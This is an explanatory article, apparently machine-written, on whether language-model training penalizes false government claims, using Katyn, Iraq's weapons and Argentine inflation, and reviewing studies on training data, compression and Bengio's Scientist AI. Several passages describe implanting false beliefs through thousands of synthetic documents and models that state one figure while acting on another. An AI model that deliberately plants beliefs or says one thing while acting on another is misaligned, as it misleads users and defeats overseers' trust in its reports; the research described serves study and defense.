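# Next-token prediction and outcome feedback as checks on false official claims in language models

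## What would it mean for training to penalize a false official claim?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, almost a billion people now use these programs and similar systems for work and learning. The programs learn partly from what governments publish, which is sometimes false.

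Next-token prediction and outcome feedback are two kinds of training signal, or ways of computing the score that training uses to change a model. In next-token prediction, the score depends on how well the model predicted a text. In outcome feedback, it depends on what happened after the model answered or acted, such as whether its code passed a test or an event it forecast took place. A state can fill schoolbooks, newspapers and websites with a false claim, and a model that predicts those texts well will tend to repeat it.

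### How developers train a language model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that developers build a network of simple connected units and let it learn from large quantities of data, rather than writing out instructions for each task. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. A mistake is whatever the training signal counts as one, and nothing else in the procedure checks whether a claim is true.

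The first and longest phase is pretraining. Developers collect a corpus, the body of text on which the model will train, and choose what to include. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token. The lower the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the larger the penalty. Suppose the corpus consists of Soviet schoolbooks and the model has read "the Polish officers at Katyn died at the hands of the". The next word is "Germans", so training adjusts the weights to make "Germans" more probable.

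Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues. This changes the training material more than the method. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a study of how to tell which texts a model trained on, describes fine-tuning as next-token prediction on pairs of prompts and responses. Next, in preference training, people or other AI systems pick the better of two candidate answers, and the model learns to favour answers like the ones they picked.

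In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs instead of copying a given text. Each output receives a score, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy this training uses, describes two jobs running side by side, a generator that produces attempts and a trainer that updates the model on them. In one common form, a second model trained on human preferences supplies the score. In another, the reward is verifiable, meaning that a program with fixed rules can compute it by checking the answer, as in mathematics or code.

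Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how the stages fit together. Its developers pretrained a base model in three phases, which their report *Olmo 3* (2025) lists as pretraining proper, midtraining and an extension to longer texts. They then fine-tuned it on worked examples of reasoning. The version built for reasoning went straight on to preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, while another version had further fine-tuning before those two stages.

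Researchers disagree about how much later training stages can change what a model learned in pretraining. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes an influential view that a model gains its knowledge during pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it format and style. If that is right, a falsehood learned from the pretraining corpus may be hard to correct later. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use. However, gains in mathematics and coding need not change what a model has learned about history.

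### State-endorsed claims

A state-endorsed claim is a factual statement that a government asserts or requires others to assert, and that can be checked against evidence. It may be true or false. One example is "Inflation was 8% last year," which anyone with enough price data can check. The term excludes statements such as "Our system is just," because people who agree on every fact may still disagree about justice.

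A sentence often combines a factual claim with a judgment. "Iraq's weapons are an intolerable threat" contains the factual claim that the weapons exist and a judgment about how much danger a country should tolerate. Inspectors can refute the claim but not the judgment. Definitions also involve judgment. An inflation rate depends on which goods are in the basket and how much each one counts, and a statistics office may reasonably choose among several baskets. Once it has chosen, the figure it reports for that basket is either right or wrong.

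A government can also influence what others assert. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compared how models from China and elsewhere answered 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more inaccurate statements, and the gap was smaller on less sensitive questions. The study is observational. It suggests that regulation may be an important factor, but does not claim to show that regulation caused the difference.

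### Three false claims

#### Katyn

In September 1939 the Soviet Union occupied eastern Poland and detained around 250,000 Polish soldiers, policemen and officials. The European Court of Human Rights described what followed in *Janowiec and Others v. Russia* (2013), a case brought by victims' relatives. On 5 March 1940 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, ordered the NKVD, the secret police, to shoot some 14,700 prisoners in camps and 11,000 in prisons. The NKVD killed them in April and May, some of them in the Katyn Forest near Smolensk.

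Germany later captured the area, and in 1943 an international commission of twelve forensic experts recovered the remains of 4,243 officers from the graves there and concluded that the Soviet authorities were responsible. Moscow blamed Germany. After the Red Army retook the district, a Soviet commission under Nikolai Burdenko announced on 22 January 1944 that the Germans had shot the prisoners in the autumn of 1941. A Soviet prosecutor repeated the charge at the Nuremberg trial of German leaders and put the number of victims at 11,000. The tribunal heard three witnesses for each side, and its judgment did not mention Katyn.

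The Soviet government held to its account until 13 April 1990. On that day Mikhail Gorbachev gave the Polish president documents on the massacre, and the state news agency named the NKVD's chief, Lavrentiy Beria, and his subordinates as directly responsible. The Los Angeles Times (1990) said the statement reversed almost half a century of denials. Poland received the Politburo's order in October 1992.

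#### Iraq's weapons

In 2002 and 2003 the American and British governments said that Iraq had stockpiles of banned weapons. RFE/RL's *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded* (2004) describes the threat of such weapons as the two governments' main stated reason for invading in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, a search team under the CIA, then spent 16 months looking for the weapons.

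Its final report, the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), judged that Iraq destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The team found no credible indication that Iraq resumed producing chemical munitions afterwards. It concentrated on 11 major depots with possible links to chemical weapons, and established that there had been no chemical weapons activity at Musayyib, the depot with the strongest suspected link. Charles Duelfer, who led the group, told a Senate committee on 6 October 2004 that Iraq had also destroyed its biological stocks and ended its nuclear weapons program after the 1991 war (*Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*, Arms Control Today).

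Iraq owned too many conventional munitions for inspectors to examine them all, so they searched the most likely sites. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group also recovered a small number of chemical munitions from before 1991 and expected that more might turn up. The search refuted the claim that Iraq had stockpiles, but not the much weaker claim that some old shell remained somewhere in the country.

Related claims were more accurate. According to the same report, Saddam Hussein meant to resume a chemical program once sanctions ended, and Iraq could probably have made large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months. Iraq's government had also made false claims, telling the United Nations in 1991 that it had given up weapons it was keeping. A model that simply learned to disbelieve the US government about Iraq, or to believe the Iraqi government, would get several of these questions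 wrong.

#### Argentine inflation

In January 2007 the Argentine government took control of INDEC, the national statistics institute, and dismissed the people who computed the consumer price index. Official annual inflation stayed below 9.7% that year, while expected inflation in surveys reached 30% by December. Officials rejected rival estimates, saying that private samples were small and unrepresentative.

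Cavallo (2013) avoided that objection in *Online and official price indexes*. From October 2007 to March 2011, a program visited the website of Argentina's largest supermarket every day and recorded the price of every product. Cavallo averaged the price changes within each category of goods, combined the categories using the government's own weights, and compared the result with the official index for the same categories. Online prices rose by an average of 20.14% a year, compared with 8.38% in the official index. Over the whole period, the online index more than doubled, while the official one grew by 35%.

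Cavallo kept the official weights, so a different choice of basket cannot explain the gap. His method does not generally give higher inflation than official figures. It gave 3.00% for Chile, against an official 3.19%, and 27.43% for Venezuela, against 29.38%. He also tried a second supermarket, an index of price-controlled goods only, and a copy of the basic food basket that INDEC used to measure extreme poverty, and found a gap each time. In the food basket, prices had risen 91% by March 2011, against an official 31%. The study leaves out everything that supermarkets do not sell, which is about half of the Argentine index by weight.

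Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) must supply it with accurate data. The IMF found Argentina in breach of that duty in July 2011, and on 1 February 2013 it issued a declaration of censure over the country's price and output figures (IMF, 2013). It lifted the censure in November 2016 and commended a new government's efforts to improve the data (*Press Release No. 16/497*, 2016).

A criminal court later convicted Guillermo Moreno, the former trade secretary, of tampering with INDEC's figures and gave him a three-year conditional sentence, the Buenos Aires Times reported. According to La Voz, the conduct that the court found proven ran from Easter 2006 to January 2007, so the conviction is evidence of how the interference began but weaker evidence for the long run of false figures that followed. The prices are better evidence for those later years.

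#### How the cases differ

No future result in a shop or laboratory depends on who fired the shots at Katyn in 1940, and for decades only the Soviet party leader could open the file that held the decisive papers. The claim about Iraq concerned objects that an inspection could find or fail to find at the time, but once the search had ended, that claim too became a matter of record. Everyday evidence contradicted Argentina's figure, and anyone who relied on it to agree a wage, price a loan or plan a month's shopping would soon have been short of money. Feedback from outcomes would therefore probably have the most evidence to work with in Argentina's case and the least in Katyn's.

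### A test for training signals

The test applied to each training signal from here on is this reference's own, and not a standard from the literature. A signal penalizes a false claim only if:

1. the model states or uses the claim in an output that receives a score;
2. the score depends on whether the claim is true;
3. the score comes from something the state does not write;
4. the correction reaches the claim itself and not just the one task.

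Much of training fails the first condition on this list because the claim never comes up. A model solving algebra problems has no reason to mention Katyn. A grader also has no claim to mark when the model refuses to answer. But a model can expose a claim to correction without stating it, for example by using the official inflation figure of 8% to plan a household budget in Buenos Aires.

Reinforcement learning works by comparing attempts, so a model learns little when they all score the same. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* mentions that the makers of Olmo 3 discarded prompts on which the model already succeeded too often, because it learned too little from them. Likewise, if every attempt repeats the false official account, all of them earn the same low score, and training has no better attempt to reinforce.

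Fewer training scores depend on truth than it seems. Many measure resemblance to a text or a rater's approval, and a rater who learned the Soviet account of Katyn at school would mark the true answer down. Next-token prediction measures only resemblance. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematics with equal numbers of correct and consistently wrong solutions, and the models mostly showed no preference for the correct ones.

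The score should depend on the truth, and the state should not write it. Official sources are often accurate, so a scoring procedure that copies them can look sound and still fail where the official claim is false. A quiz on Chilean inflation, with an answer key copied from the statistics office, would reward nearly the right number. The same procedure applied to Argentina would reward the false official figure of 8% and penalize the more accurate 20%. Someone who had checked the procedure only on Chile would not have noticed the problem. Penalizing every official figure would not solve it, because that would do as much harm in Chile as good in Argentina.

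"Write" has to mean control over the result. The Iraq Survey Group belonged to the government whose claim it refuted, but officials in Washington could not make stockpiles exist where there were none. Conversely, a private source may just repeat the official number. In February 2011, Argentina's government threatened economists with fines and jail if they kept publishing their own estimates, and Cavallo writes that most of them gave in. A grader would then have found fewer private estimates. A source can also be independent of one state without being neutral. The experts at Katyn in 1943 worked in territory held by Germany, which was the other suspect.

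A correction must reach the claim itself, because a model could otherwise improve its predictions while still repeating the claim. If developers reward a model for predicting supermarket bills in Buenos Aires, it could learn that official inflation was false. It could also learn to multiply the official figure by 2.4 whenever the task is a shopping bill, while still answering "8%" to anyone who asks about inflation. This shortcut would work unusually well with the Argentine data. Cavallo found that the official series closely followed the ups and downs of the online one and differed only in level, and that a third of the online rate reproduced the official series well. Many tasks use the same weights, so a correction may well spread from one to another, but scoring the bills doesn't require it to.

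All four conditions are necessary, but a signal that meets them may still be weak. Its strength depends on how often the claim comes up in scored outputs and how much the score drops when the model relies on it, relative to how often the corpus repeats the official version.

### Working belief and assertion

On 3 March 1959 Aleksandr Shelepin, the head of the KGB, wrote to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that the NKVD had shot 21,857 people in the 1940 operation. He proposed destroying most of the files in case an accident exposed the operation. His note, which the European Court of Human Rights reproduced, also said that the 1944 inquiry had confirmed "the official version". The Soviet Union continued to deny its guilt, although Shelepin's plan made sense only if it was guilty.

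A language model can show the same split between its working belief and its assertion. Its working belief is whatever its predictions and actions depend on, and its assertion is what it states when someone asks. The word "belief" here implies nothing about an inner life. Laubrock, for example, found information in the internal states of several models that their answers did not use.

Each signal should therefore be judged by its effect on both the model's working belief and its assertions. Scoring a model's purchases or forecasts can correct its working belief, but may not change its answers about official statistics. If training scores only the answers, the model could learn to state the truth about Argentine prices while it still budgets at 8%. The same distinction applies to evidence about models. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* measured responses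 to questions, so its results concern assertion and don't show whether a model has absorbed the official line or only learned not to contradict it.

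## What does next-token prediction reward when the corpus repeats a falsehood?

If most of the corpus repeats a falsehood, a model trained by next-token prediction achieves its lowest loss by repeating the falsehood about as often as the corpus does. This follows from the formula for the loss. True statements may have an indirect advantage, since they are consistent with one another and so may be easier to learn, but this is less certain.

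### The loss and its lowest value

Let q(w | c) be the probability that the model assigns to the token w given the context c. The penalty is −ln q(w | c), where w is the token that comes next in the corpus. It is 0 when that token has probability 1 and 0.69 when it has probability one half, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The penalty is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The cross-entropy loss is the average penalty over the corpus.

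Now write p(w | c) for the share of times that w follows c in the corpus. The average penalty after the context c is

−Σ p(w | c) ln q(w | c),

where the sum runs over all tokens. This equals

−Σ p(w | c) ln p(w | c) + Σ p(w | c) ln [p(w | c) / q(w | c)].

The sum before the plus sign is the entropy of the corpus, which measures how unpredictable the next token is even to someone who knows every frequency in the corpus. Training cannot change it. The sum after the plus sign is the divergence of the model from the corpus, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p for every token. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the corpus's conditional distribution, whether or not what the corpus says is true.

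Suppose that in 95% of the documents about Katyn the words "died at the hands of the" lead to "Germans", and in the other 5% to "Soviets". Suppose also that nothing earlier in the text shows which kind of document it is. The average loss on that one word depends on the model's probabilities as follows:

| Probability of "Germans" | Probability of "Soviets" | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.24 |
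| 95% | 5% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 5% | 95% | 2.85 |

Suppose the corpus states the falsehood 95% of the time and the truth 5% of the time. A model that matches these frequencies has a loss of 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 3.00, or about 0.20 nats, which is the entropy of the corpus distribution. A model that puts 95% on the truth has a loss of 0.95 × 3.00 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 2.85 nats. The difference of 2.65 nats is the KL divergence, the extra loss the model incurs by favoring the truth. A model that was certain of the truth would have an infinite loss.

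The 99% row shows a limit on this pressure, because a model that nearly drops the minority account also does worse than one that matches the corpus. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's raw score, which the model converts into a probability, is q(w | c) − p(w | c), the model's probability for the token minus its frequency in the corpus after context c. Training therefore strongly lowers the probability of "Soviets" if the model starts at 95%, but leaves it unchanged at 5%. As a result, next-token prediction preserves a dissenting account at about its frequency in the corpus.

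That frequency measures how many documents repeat a claim, not how much independent evidence supports it. A thousand newspapers that reprint one news agency's dispatch add a thousand documents, even though their editors knew nothing more than the agency did. One word about Katyn is also a tiny part of a large corpus, so a small model may never learn the official account well. This doesn't make the model more likely to learn the truth, because nothing else in the loss rewards it.

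In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans and colleagues observed that OpenAI's model GPT-3 reproduced common false statements, and thought it likely did so because it was good at its training objective. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans built a test of how far models mimic human falsehoods.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) compared models trained on false documents with models trained on matched truthful ones. At a dose of 1,000, eight models gave the false answer to between 95.8% and 100% of direct questions. In a game called Guess the Capital, where models answered factual questions by choosing a card, choices that fitted the falsehood were only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more common than after truthful training. The false documents had changed the models' assertions much more than their decisions. The study also found cases where decisions changed more than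 assertions, so answers to direct questions don't reliably show how deeply a falsehood has affected a model.

### Facts missing from the corpus

A state can also remove text. If censors delete the 5% of documents that blame the Soviets, the entropy on that word falls to zero, and a model reaches zero loss by giving "Germans" a probability of 1. A token that never occurs has p = 0 in the formula, so giving it a high probability doesn't lower the loss. Because probabilities must add up to 1, a model that kept 5% on "Soviets" would give "Germans" only 95% and have a loss of 0.05 nats each time the sentence came up.

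When the corpus omits a subject entirely, the loss contains no term for it, and every answer scores the same. The model's answer then depends on how it extends patterns from the rest of the corpus. For example, no corpus of Soviet publications from before 1990 could have contained the Politburo's secret 1940 order to shoot Polish prisoners. A model might still have guessed at such an order from what it had read about other shootings by the NKVD, but training would not have rewarded the guess.

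Partial suppression reduces a claim's share of the corpus. Suppose that private estimates had made up 30% of the inflation rates printed in Argentina, and that the government's threats against economists cut their share to 5%. The best probability for a model to give them would also fall from 30% to 5%, although shop prices had not changed. Developers can change what the model is rewarded for in the other direction, for example by adding foreign newspapers or opened archives to the corpus.

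### The argument that truth is cheaper to encode

One reply to this starts from the link between prediction and file compression. A program can use a model's predictions to store a text, using about −log₂ q bits for a token to which the model gave probability q, so a model with a lower loss produces a shorter file. In the Katyn example, the disputed word takes about 0.29 bits with the model that matches the corpus and about 4.1 with the model that favours the truth.

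According to the reply, truth has an advantage across the corpus as a whole. True statements describe a single world, so they constrain one another. A model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can predict any number of correct sums, but it has to memorise each careless mistake separately. A model of limited size would do best to learn the rules and treat the mistakes as noise. In *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, the first version of the study of mathematics models mentioned earlier, Krestnikov (2026) proposed that compression favours truth only when the falsehoods are inconsistent with one another.

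The loss is still lowest when the model's predictions match the corpus's own distribution, so the reply applies only to what a limited model learns before reaching that minimum and what it predicts in contexts missing from the corpus. Both matter in practice because no real model matches its corpus perfectly and users ask questions that nobody has written down before.

### Krestnikov's experiments

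Krestnikov tested the idea by training models from scratch on step-by-step solutions to problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. The main experiments used models with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters. In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

The wrong solutions contained either random or coherent errors. For random errors, a program corrupted one step in a plausible way, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. For coherent errors, the wrong solutions to every problem of the same type used the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. If compression favours truth because mistakes are hard to encode, the correct answer should have an advantage over random errors but not over a coherent rule.

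The first version of the study counted how often a model gave the correct answer a higher probability than one sampled wrong answer. This measure overstates the model's preference for correct answers when there are many possible mistakes. Suppose a corpus gives the right answer half the time and each of five different mistakes a tenth of the time. A model that copies those frequencies will rank the right answer above the sampled mistake in every comparison, even though it has no preference for correct answers.

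In the revised version, Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong answer the error program could produce and divided the probability of the correct answer by the combined probability of the correct answer and all the wrong ones. Since right and wrong solutions were equally common, a model that only copied frequencies would score 50%.

When the errors were random, the correct answer's share was 59.0% at 86 million parameters. Comparing it with a single sampled error would have given 77.6%. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct answer on this corpus, but the measure is biased low for small models and could have missed a slight preference. On a second corpus, where each problem appeared only once, the share was 59.4% at 86 million parameters and 57.6% at 12 million. When the errors followed one coherent false rule, the share was 50.1% at 86 million parameters.

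A further experiment varied how easily a model could tell which mistake was coming. The wrong answer to a multiplication was the right answer plus a number from a table of ten entries, and in the easiest version the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem picked the entry. The pattern held in models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters:

| How the corpus chose its wrong answer | Share on the correct answer |
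|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By one false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| By one visible digit | 43.1–44.7% |
| No wrong answers at all | 96.4–99.0% |

When Krestnikov compared the correct answer only with the wrong answer that the visible digit determined, the correct one held 64% to 72%, so the share for the visible digit doesn't show that the models had come to prefer the falsehood. At 474 million parameters, the two measures together imply that very roughly 43% of the probability went to the correct answer, 24% to the wrong answer in the corpus and 33% to other wrong answers. The models may have moved towards the false system or just become less sure of the right answer, and the saved data cannot separate these explanations. When the choice depended on two or three digits and was harder to learn, the share went back to nearly 50%.

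The frequency of false solutions in the training data had a large effect. When the errors were coherent and 60% of solutions were false, a model of 3.5 million parameters gave the false answer the higher probability in 72% of pairs. When 80% were false, it did so in 90%. These figures are shares of pairs, not the probabilities the model assigned, and they come only from the smallest model. The flaw in the earlier measure does not affect them, because each problem had just one false answer.

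By contrast, errors that varied did not outweigh the truth so easily. In one test, with two runs at 86 million parameters, each problem appeared with one correct solution and four different random errors. A model that copied these frequencies would have given the correct answer 20%, but the trained models gave it 36%.

Krestnikov withdrew three claims from the first version because the preference for correct answers does not grow steadily with the complexity of the false system, coherent errors do not push the correct answer below chance, and the effect does not appear at every model size. He also reports an exception to the main result, in which a single false rule of a different construction left the correct answer with 55.6% at 86 million parameters and above 50% at every size he tried. It is therefore still unknown which properties of a false rule decide the outcome. All the models were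 far smaller than commercial ones, and he makes no claims about production models.

### Is an official account more like a rule or like scattered errors?

False official accounts usually look more like errors that follow a single rule than like independent mistakes, which would vary from writer to writer. A government that controls its press can require everyone to repeat one version. The Soviet version of Katyn, for example, had a fixed culprit and a fixed date, the autumn of 1941.

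Argentina's official inflation rate was roughly a third of the rate Cavallo estimated from online prices. A model that had learned the real rate could therefore predict the official one with one rule, dividing by about three, much as Krestnikov's models could learn one wrong rule for each type of problem.

The mathematical experiments may even overstate how much compression favours the truth in a case like Katyn. A correct sum follows from rules that also produce millions of other correct sums. But the killers' identity can't be derived from a general rule, so a model has to memorise the answer whether it is true or false, and "Germans" takes up no more room than "Soviets". Compression favours a true claim only if the claim is connected to other things the model has to predict anyway.

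#### Accounts that change

A government may also change its story, as Moscow did over Katyn in 1990. A model can still predict the official account easily if it has the text's date, which indicates which version to expect. In Krestnikov's experiments, the visible digit provided the same kind of cue. If officials had instead blamed a different culprit every week without any pattern, their claims would have been more like random errors, and the true account would have had a modest advantage.

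Contradictions within an official account do not necessarily raise the loss either. In one of Krestnikov's tests, the false rules made sums one too high and differences two too low, so the rules for addition and subtraction contradicted each other. The smallest model still gave the correct answer the higher probability in only 49% of pairs, because each false result was predictable from the problem. Comparing the two rules would reveal the contradiction, but the loss includes no such comparison unless a text in the corpus makes one.

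#### Accounts that clash with other data

Suppose a corpus contains memoirs in which relatives of the Katyn prisoners recall that letters stopped arriving in spring 1940, and schoolbooks that repeat the official claim that the prisoners were alive until autumn 1941. A careful historian would see a conflict, but a model can lower its loss by learning to predict the memoirs and the schoolbooks separately, and reconciling them would lower it little further. Reconciling them helps more when a single document brings the two together, for example when an author uses the letters to work out the date of the killings.

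Krestnikov has some evidence that such links help. He extended the coherent-error problems with steps that checked a result using another type of problem. At 3.5 million parameters, the correct answer then had the higher probability in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 47.2% without the checks. At 86 million parameters, the figures were 60.5% and 51.4%. However, he measured only paired comparisons here, not the share, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

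Argentina had many such links. Price lists, wage agreements and rental contracts all depended on real inflation, so the loss would penalize a model that used the official 8% to predict their next figures. As with the shopping bills, though, the model could avoid the penalty by using one rate for contracts and another for official bulletins.

Work on a larger model suggests that training can implant a plausible falsehood more firmly than one that contradicts basic science. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama 3.3, a finished 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 40,000 artificial documents that supported a false claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They tried 24 claims, one at a time. False but conceivable events, such as a golfer's refusal to join a new league, generally took hold, and so did subtle technical errors, such as a false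 account of how Roman concrete repairs itself. The model used these claims in related tasks and usually kept to them when a second model argued against them. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, were much more fragile.

Most state-endorsed claims about history are more like the false claim about the golfer than the one about gravity. A false account of who carried out the Katyn massacre contradicts archives and testimony, but little that a model needs to predict other text. The artificial documents also resembled official propaganda in supporting each claim with a detailed background story, as the Soviet commission did in its 1944 report. The experiment is still an imperfect guide to pretraining, because the model had learned from an ordinary corpus before it saw the false documents.

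### Predicting who says what

The Katyn calculation assumed that nothing in the text gave away its source. Real documents usually contain clues, such as a date, a publisher, a language or a style. A good predictor uses them. Its probability for the next word is in effect a weighted average over possible sources s:

q(w | c) = Σ P(s | c) p(w | s, c).

P(s | c) is the probability that the text so far, c, came from source s, and p(w | s, c) is how often that source continues with w. If Soviet schoolbooks always blame the Germans and émigré memoirs always blame the Soviets, being able to tell them apart from their opening lines lowers a model's loss on the disputed word from 0.20 nats to zero. Next-token prediction therefore rewards a model for learning which sources make which claims.

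*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) derives the same kind of saving for a model that tracks whether a text is truthful. Each example in its artificial corpus contained two facts, such as a country's capital and a politician's nationality, and either both were correct or both were random. A model that detected whether the first was correct could predict the second better. With many possible answers, its loss fell by the binary entropy of the share of truthful texts. This saving is again 0.20 nats if 95% of texts are truthful, and it peaks at 0.69 nats when half are. In training, small models first memorised the facts and later developed an internal signal that separated true from false texts.

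The researchers also looked for this clustering in real news articles, where annotators had judged whether each event had happened. Pairs of events that had not happened appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. Such pairs are only a rough proxy for false reporting, because an accurate article may mention several events that never happened.

Neither result gives a model access to truth independently of its corpus. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the "true" answer in the artificial corpus was the frequent one. If the same mechanism operated on a corpus in which 95% of documents blamed Germany, the model would treat the official account as "true" and an accurate memoir as an unreliable source.

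A model trained on a more balanced corpus may learn the truth and still write the falsehood. Suppose it has read the Politburo's order and the later court judgments as well as Soviet schoolbooks from 1950. If it predicts perfectly, it will write "Germans" when it continues one of the schoolbooks, because that is the word the schoolbook used. The same model will name the Soviets when it continues a court judgment from 2013, and training rewards both continuations equally.

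Knowing the truth can help a model predict the falsehood. Because the official Argentine inflation series moved with actual prices, a model that tracked those prices could predict the next official figure more accurately. The loss would then reward the model for holding a correct belief about inflation while stating a false figure in official texts.

A user's question often gives few clues about which source the answer should come from, so the model draws on a mixture of sources, weighted by how often each tends to follow text like the question. Wording taken from a Soviet schoolbook would shift the weight towards the Soviet account. Slocum and colleagues mention earlier work in which models resolved conflicts between documents by favouring claims that appeared more often or sources that looked trustworthy. Official publications tend to look trustworthy, and their claims tend to appear often.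 How far real models show this pattern with state media needs to be measured. Developers can also use post-training to change which source the model follows by default, although a model that has learned the truth may still not state it.

### Marking statements as claims

If a model can learn who says what, developers could write that information into the corpus. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes this as part of a design called Scientist AI. In a 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he called the procedure a "truthification pipeline". It replaces a sentence X with a statement that someone wrote X, unless there are strong grounds for treating X as established. The false sentence "The Germans shot the prisoners" would become the true sentence "a Soviet commission asserted in January 1944 that the Germans shot the prisoners".

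*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that would mark most ordinary text as a claim, with its source and date. It would reserve a separate factual form for direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs, and for hypotheses whose truth the model has to estimate. Whenever the corpus contains "A asserted X", the model must consider "X is true" as one of several possible explanations. It learns to give each explanation the probability that the whole body of evidence supports. A user could then ask about X in the factual form and get an estimate of whether X is true, rather than a prediction of what somebody would write.

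How much a repeated claim should count as evidence depends on how the texts were produced. Suppose a ministry dictates the text of every schoolbook. The books would blame Germany whether or not Germany was guilty, so even ten thousand of them would be no evidence either way. Suppose instead that each author had investigated independently and had a 60% chance of being right. Each book that blamed Germany would then multiply the odds of German guilt by 1.5, and ten such books would multiply them by about 58. Ordinary next-token prediction treats the two cases alike, because it rewards only accurate prediction of the books' text.

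In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Bengio gave the example of people who say the Earth is flat. He argued that even a large number of them need not persuade the model, because a shared false belief explains their statements better than a flat Earth would and fits everything else known about the planet. He added that the only data about history and society are usually claims that people have made. Katyn is therefore a much harder case than the shape of the Earth, because a model would have to work out from other claims that the schoolbooks had, in effect, a single author with a motive to lie.

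*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* answers two objections to this part of the design. The first is that marking a disputed statement as true or false takes sides in philosophy, for example on whether moral claims can be true at all. Bengio and colleagues reply that everyone can agree that a person made the statement. The second is that a model that rarely sees the factual form outside science may fail to apply it to other subjects. They reply that the model gets practice with every claim in the corpus, because it must estimate whether each one is true.

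That practice produces good estimates only if true claims tend to explain the corpus better than false ones. The paper assumes they do, arguing that facts give compact explanations that hold across many contexts, but it says this assumption still needs to be validated. Krestnikov's experiments are a reason for caution, since one consistent false rule did as well as the correct one. They don't test the proposal directly, because his models were ordinary text predictors with no separate variable for truth.

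Another requirement, that nobody has curated the data adversarially, is a more serious problem for state-endorsed claims, because censors do exactly that. If every surviving document repeats the official account, the labels will correctly record who said what, but there may be no evidence left that the speakers were wrong. The best estimate from the available evidence could still be false, as the paper acknowledges, although a careful model might at least remain uncertain.

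The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues more generally that passive data cannot settle questions of cause without further assumptions, and that a system has to act in the world to find out what causes what. Why a schoolbook blames Germany is a question of cause, since its author may have known the claim to be true or may have been ordered to write it. A commenter on the post replies that a model could assume people are usually right when they talk about causes. That assumption may be reasonable for everyday subjects, but it fails for a coordinated official falsehood.

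The labels also need care. Argentina's price index looked like a measurement, and a pipeline that put it in the factual form would have treated the false 8% as an observation. Bengio and colleagues would avoid this by treating sources as claims by default, so the figure would become "INDEC reported 8%". Applied strictly, this rule would also label Chile's accurate index a claim, and the model would have to learn from other evidence which statistics office to trust. The paper sets requirements for the labelling step but gives no finished algorithm, and nobody has yet shown that a model trained this way handles official falsehoods better than an ordinary one.

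## How much of the official line do real models absorb from text?

Official text is common in the data that real models train on, and training on it makes their answers more favourable to the government behind it. It is less certain how often models pick up false factual claims this way, because few researchers have measured it. The most detailed evidence comes from *State media control influences large language models*, a set of six studies that Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) published in *Nature*. Five of the six concern China, where the central government scripts some newspaper articles and researchers have traced them to their source.

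### State text in training data

Waight and colleagues looked for overlap between state-coordinated media, their term for news that the state scripts or selects, and the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus of about 189 million Chinese web pages. Their state media collections held 530,694 articles that party and commercial newspapers had printed on the central government's instructions, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They counted a web page as a match if it shared so many five-word sequences with a state article that one had probably copied the other, or both had copied a third text.

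About 3.1 million pages, or 1.64%, matched. That is roughly 41 times the number of pages in the corpus from Chinese Wikipedia. But a model's loss on a sentence depends on what the corpus contains in similar contexts, where the share of matching pages was often much higher. Among pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. Pages about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate.

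Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so blocking official websites would have removed only a small part of this text. The copying also makes it harder for a model to learn who says what, because official wording on an ordinary web page gives no sign of its source.

A match is evidence of copying, not of falsehood. An article that correctly lists who attended a party meeting counts as much as one that gives a false account of what happened there. The method also misses claims that people repeat in their own words, and it cannot count the pages that censors deleted.

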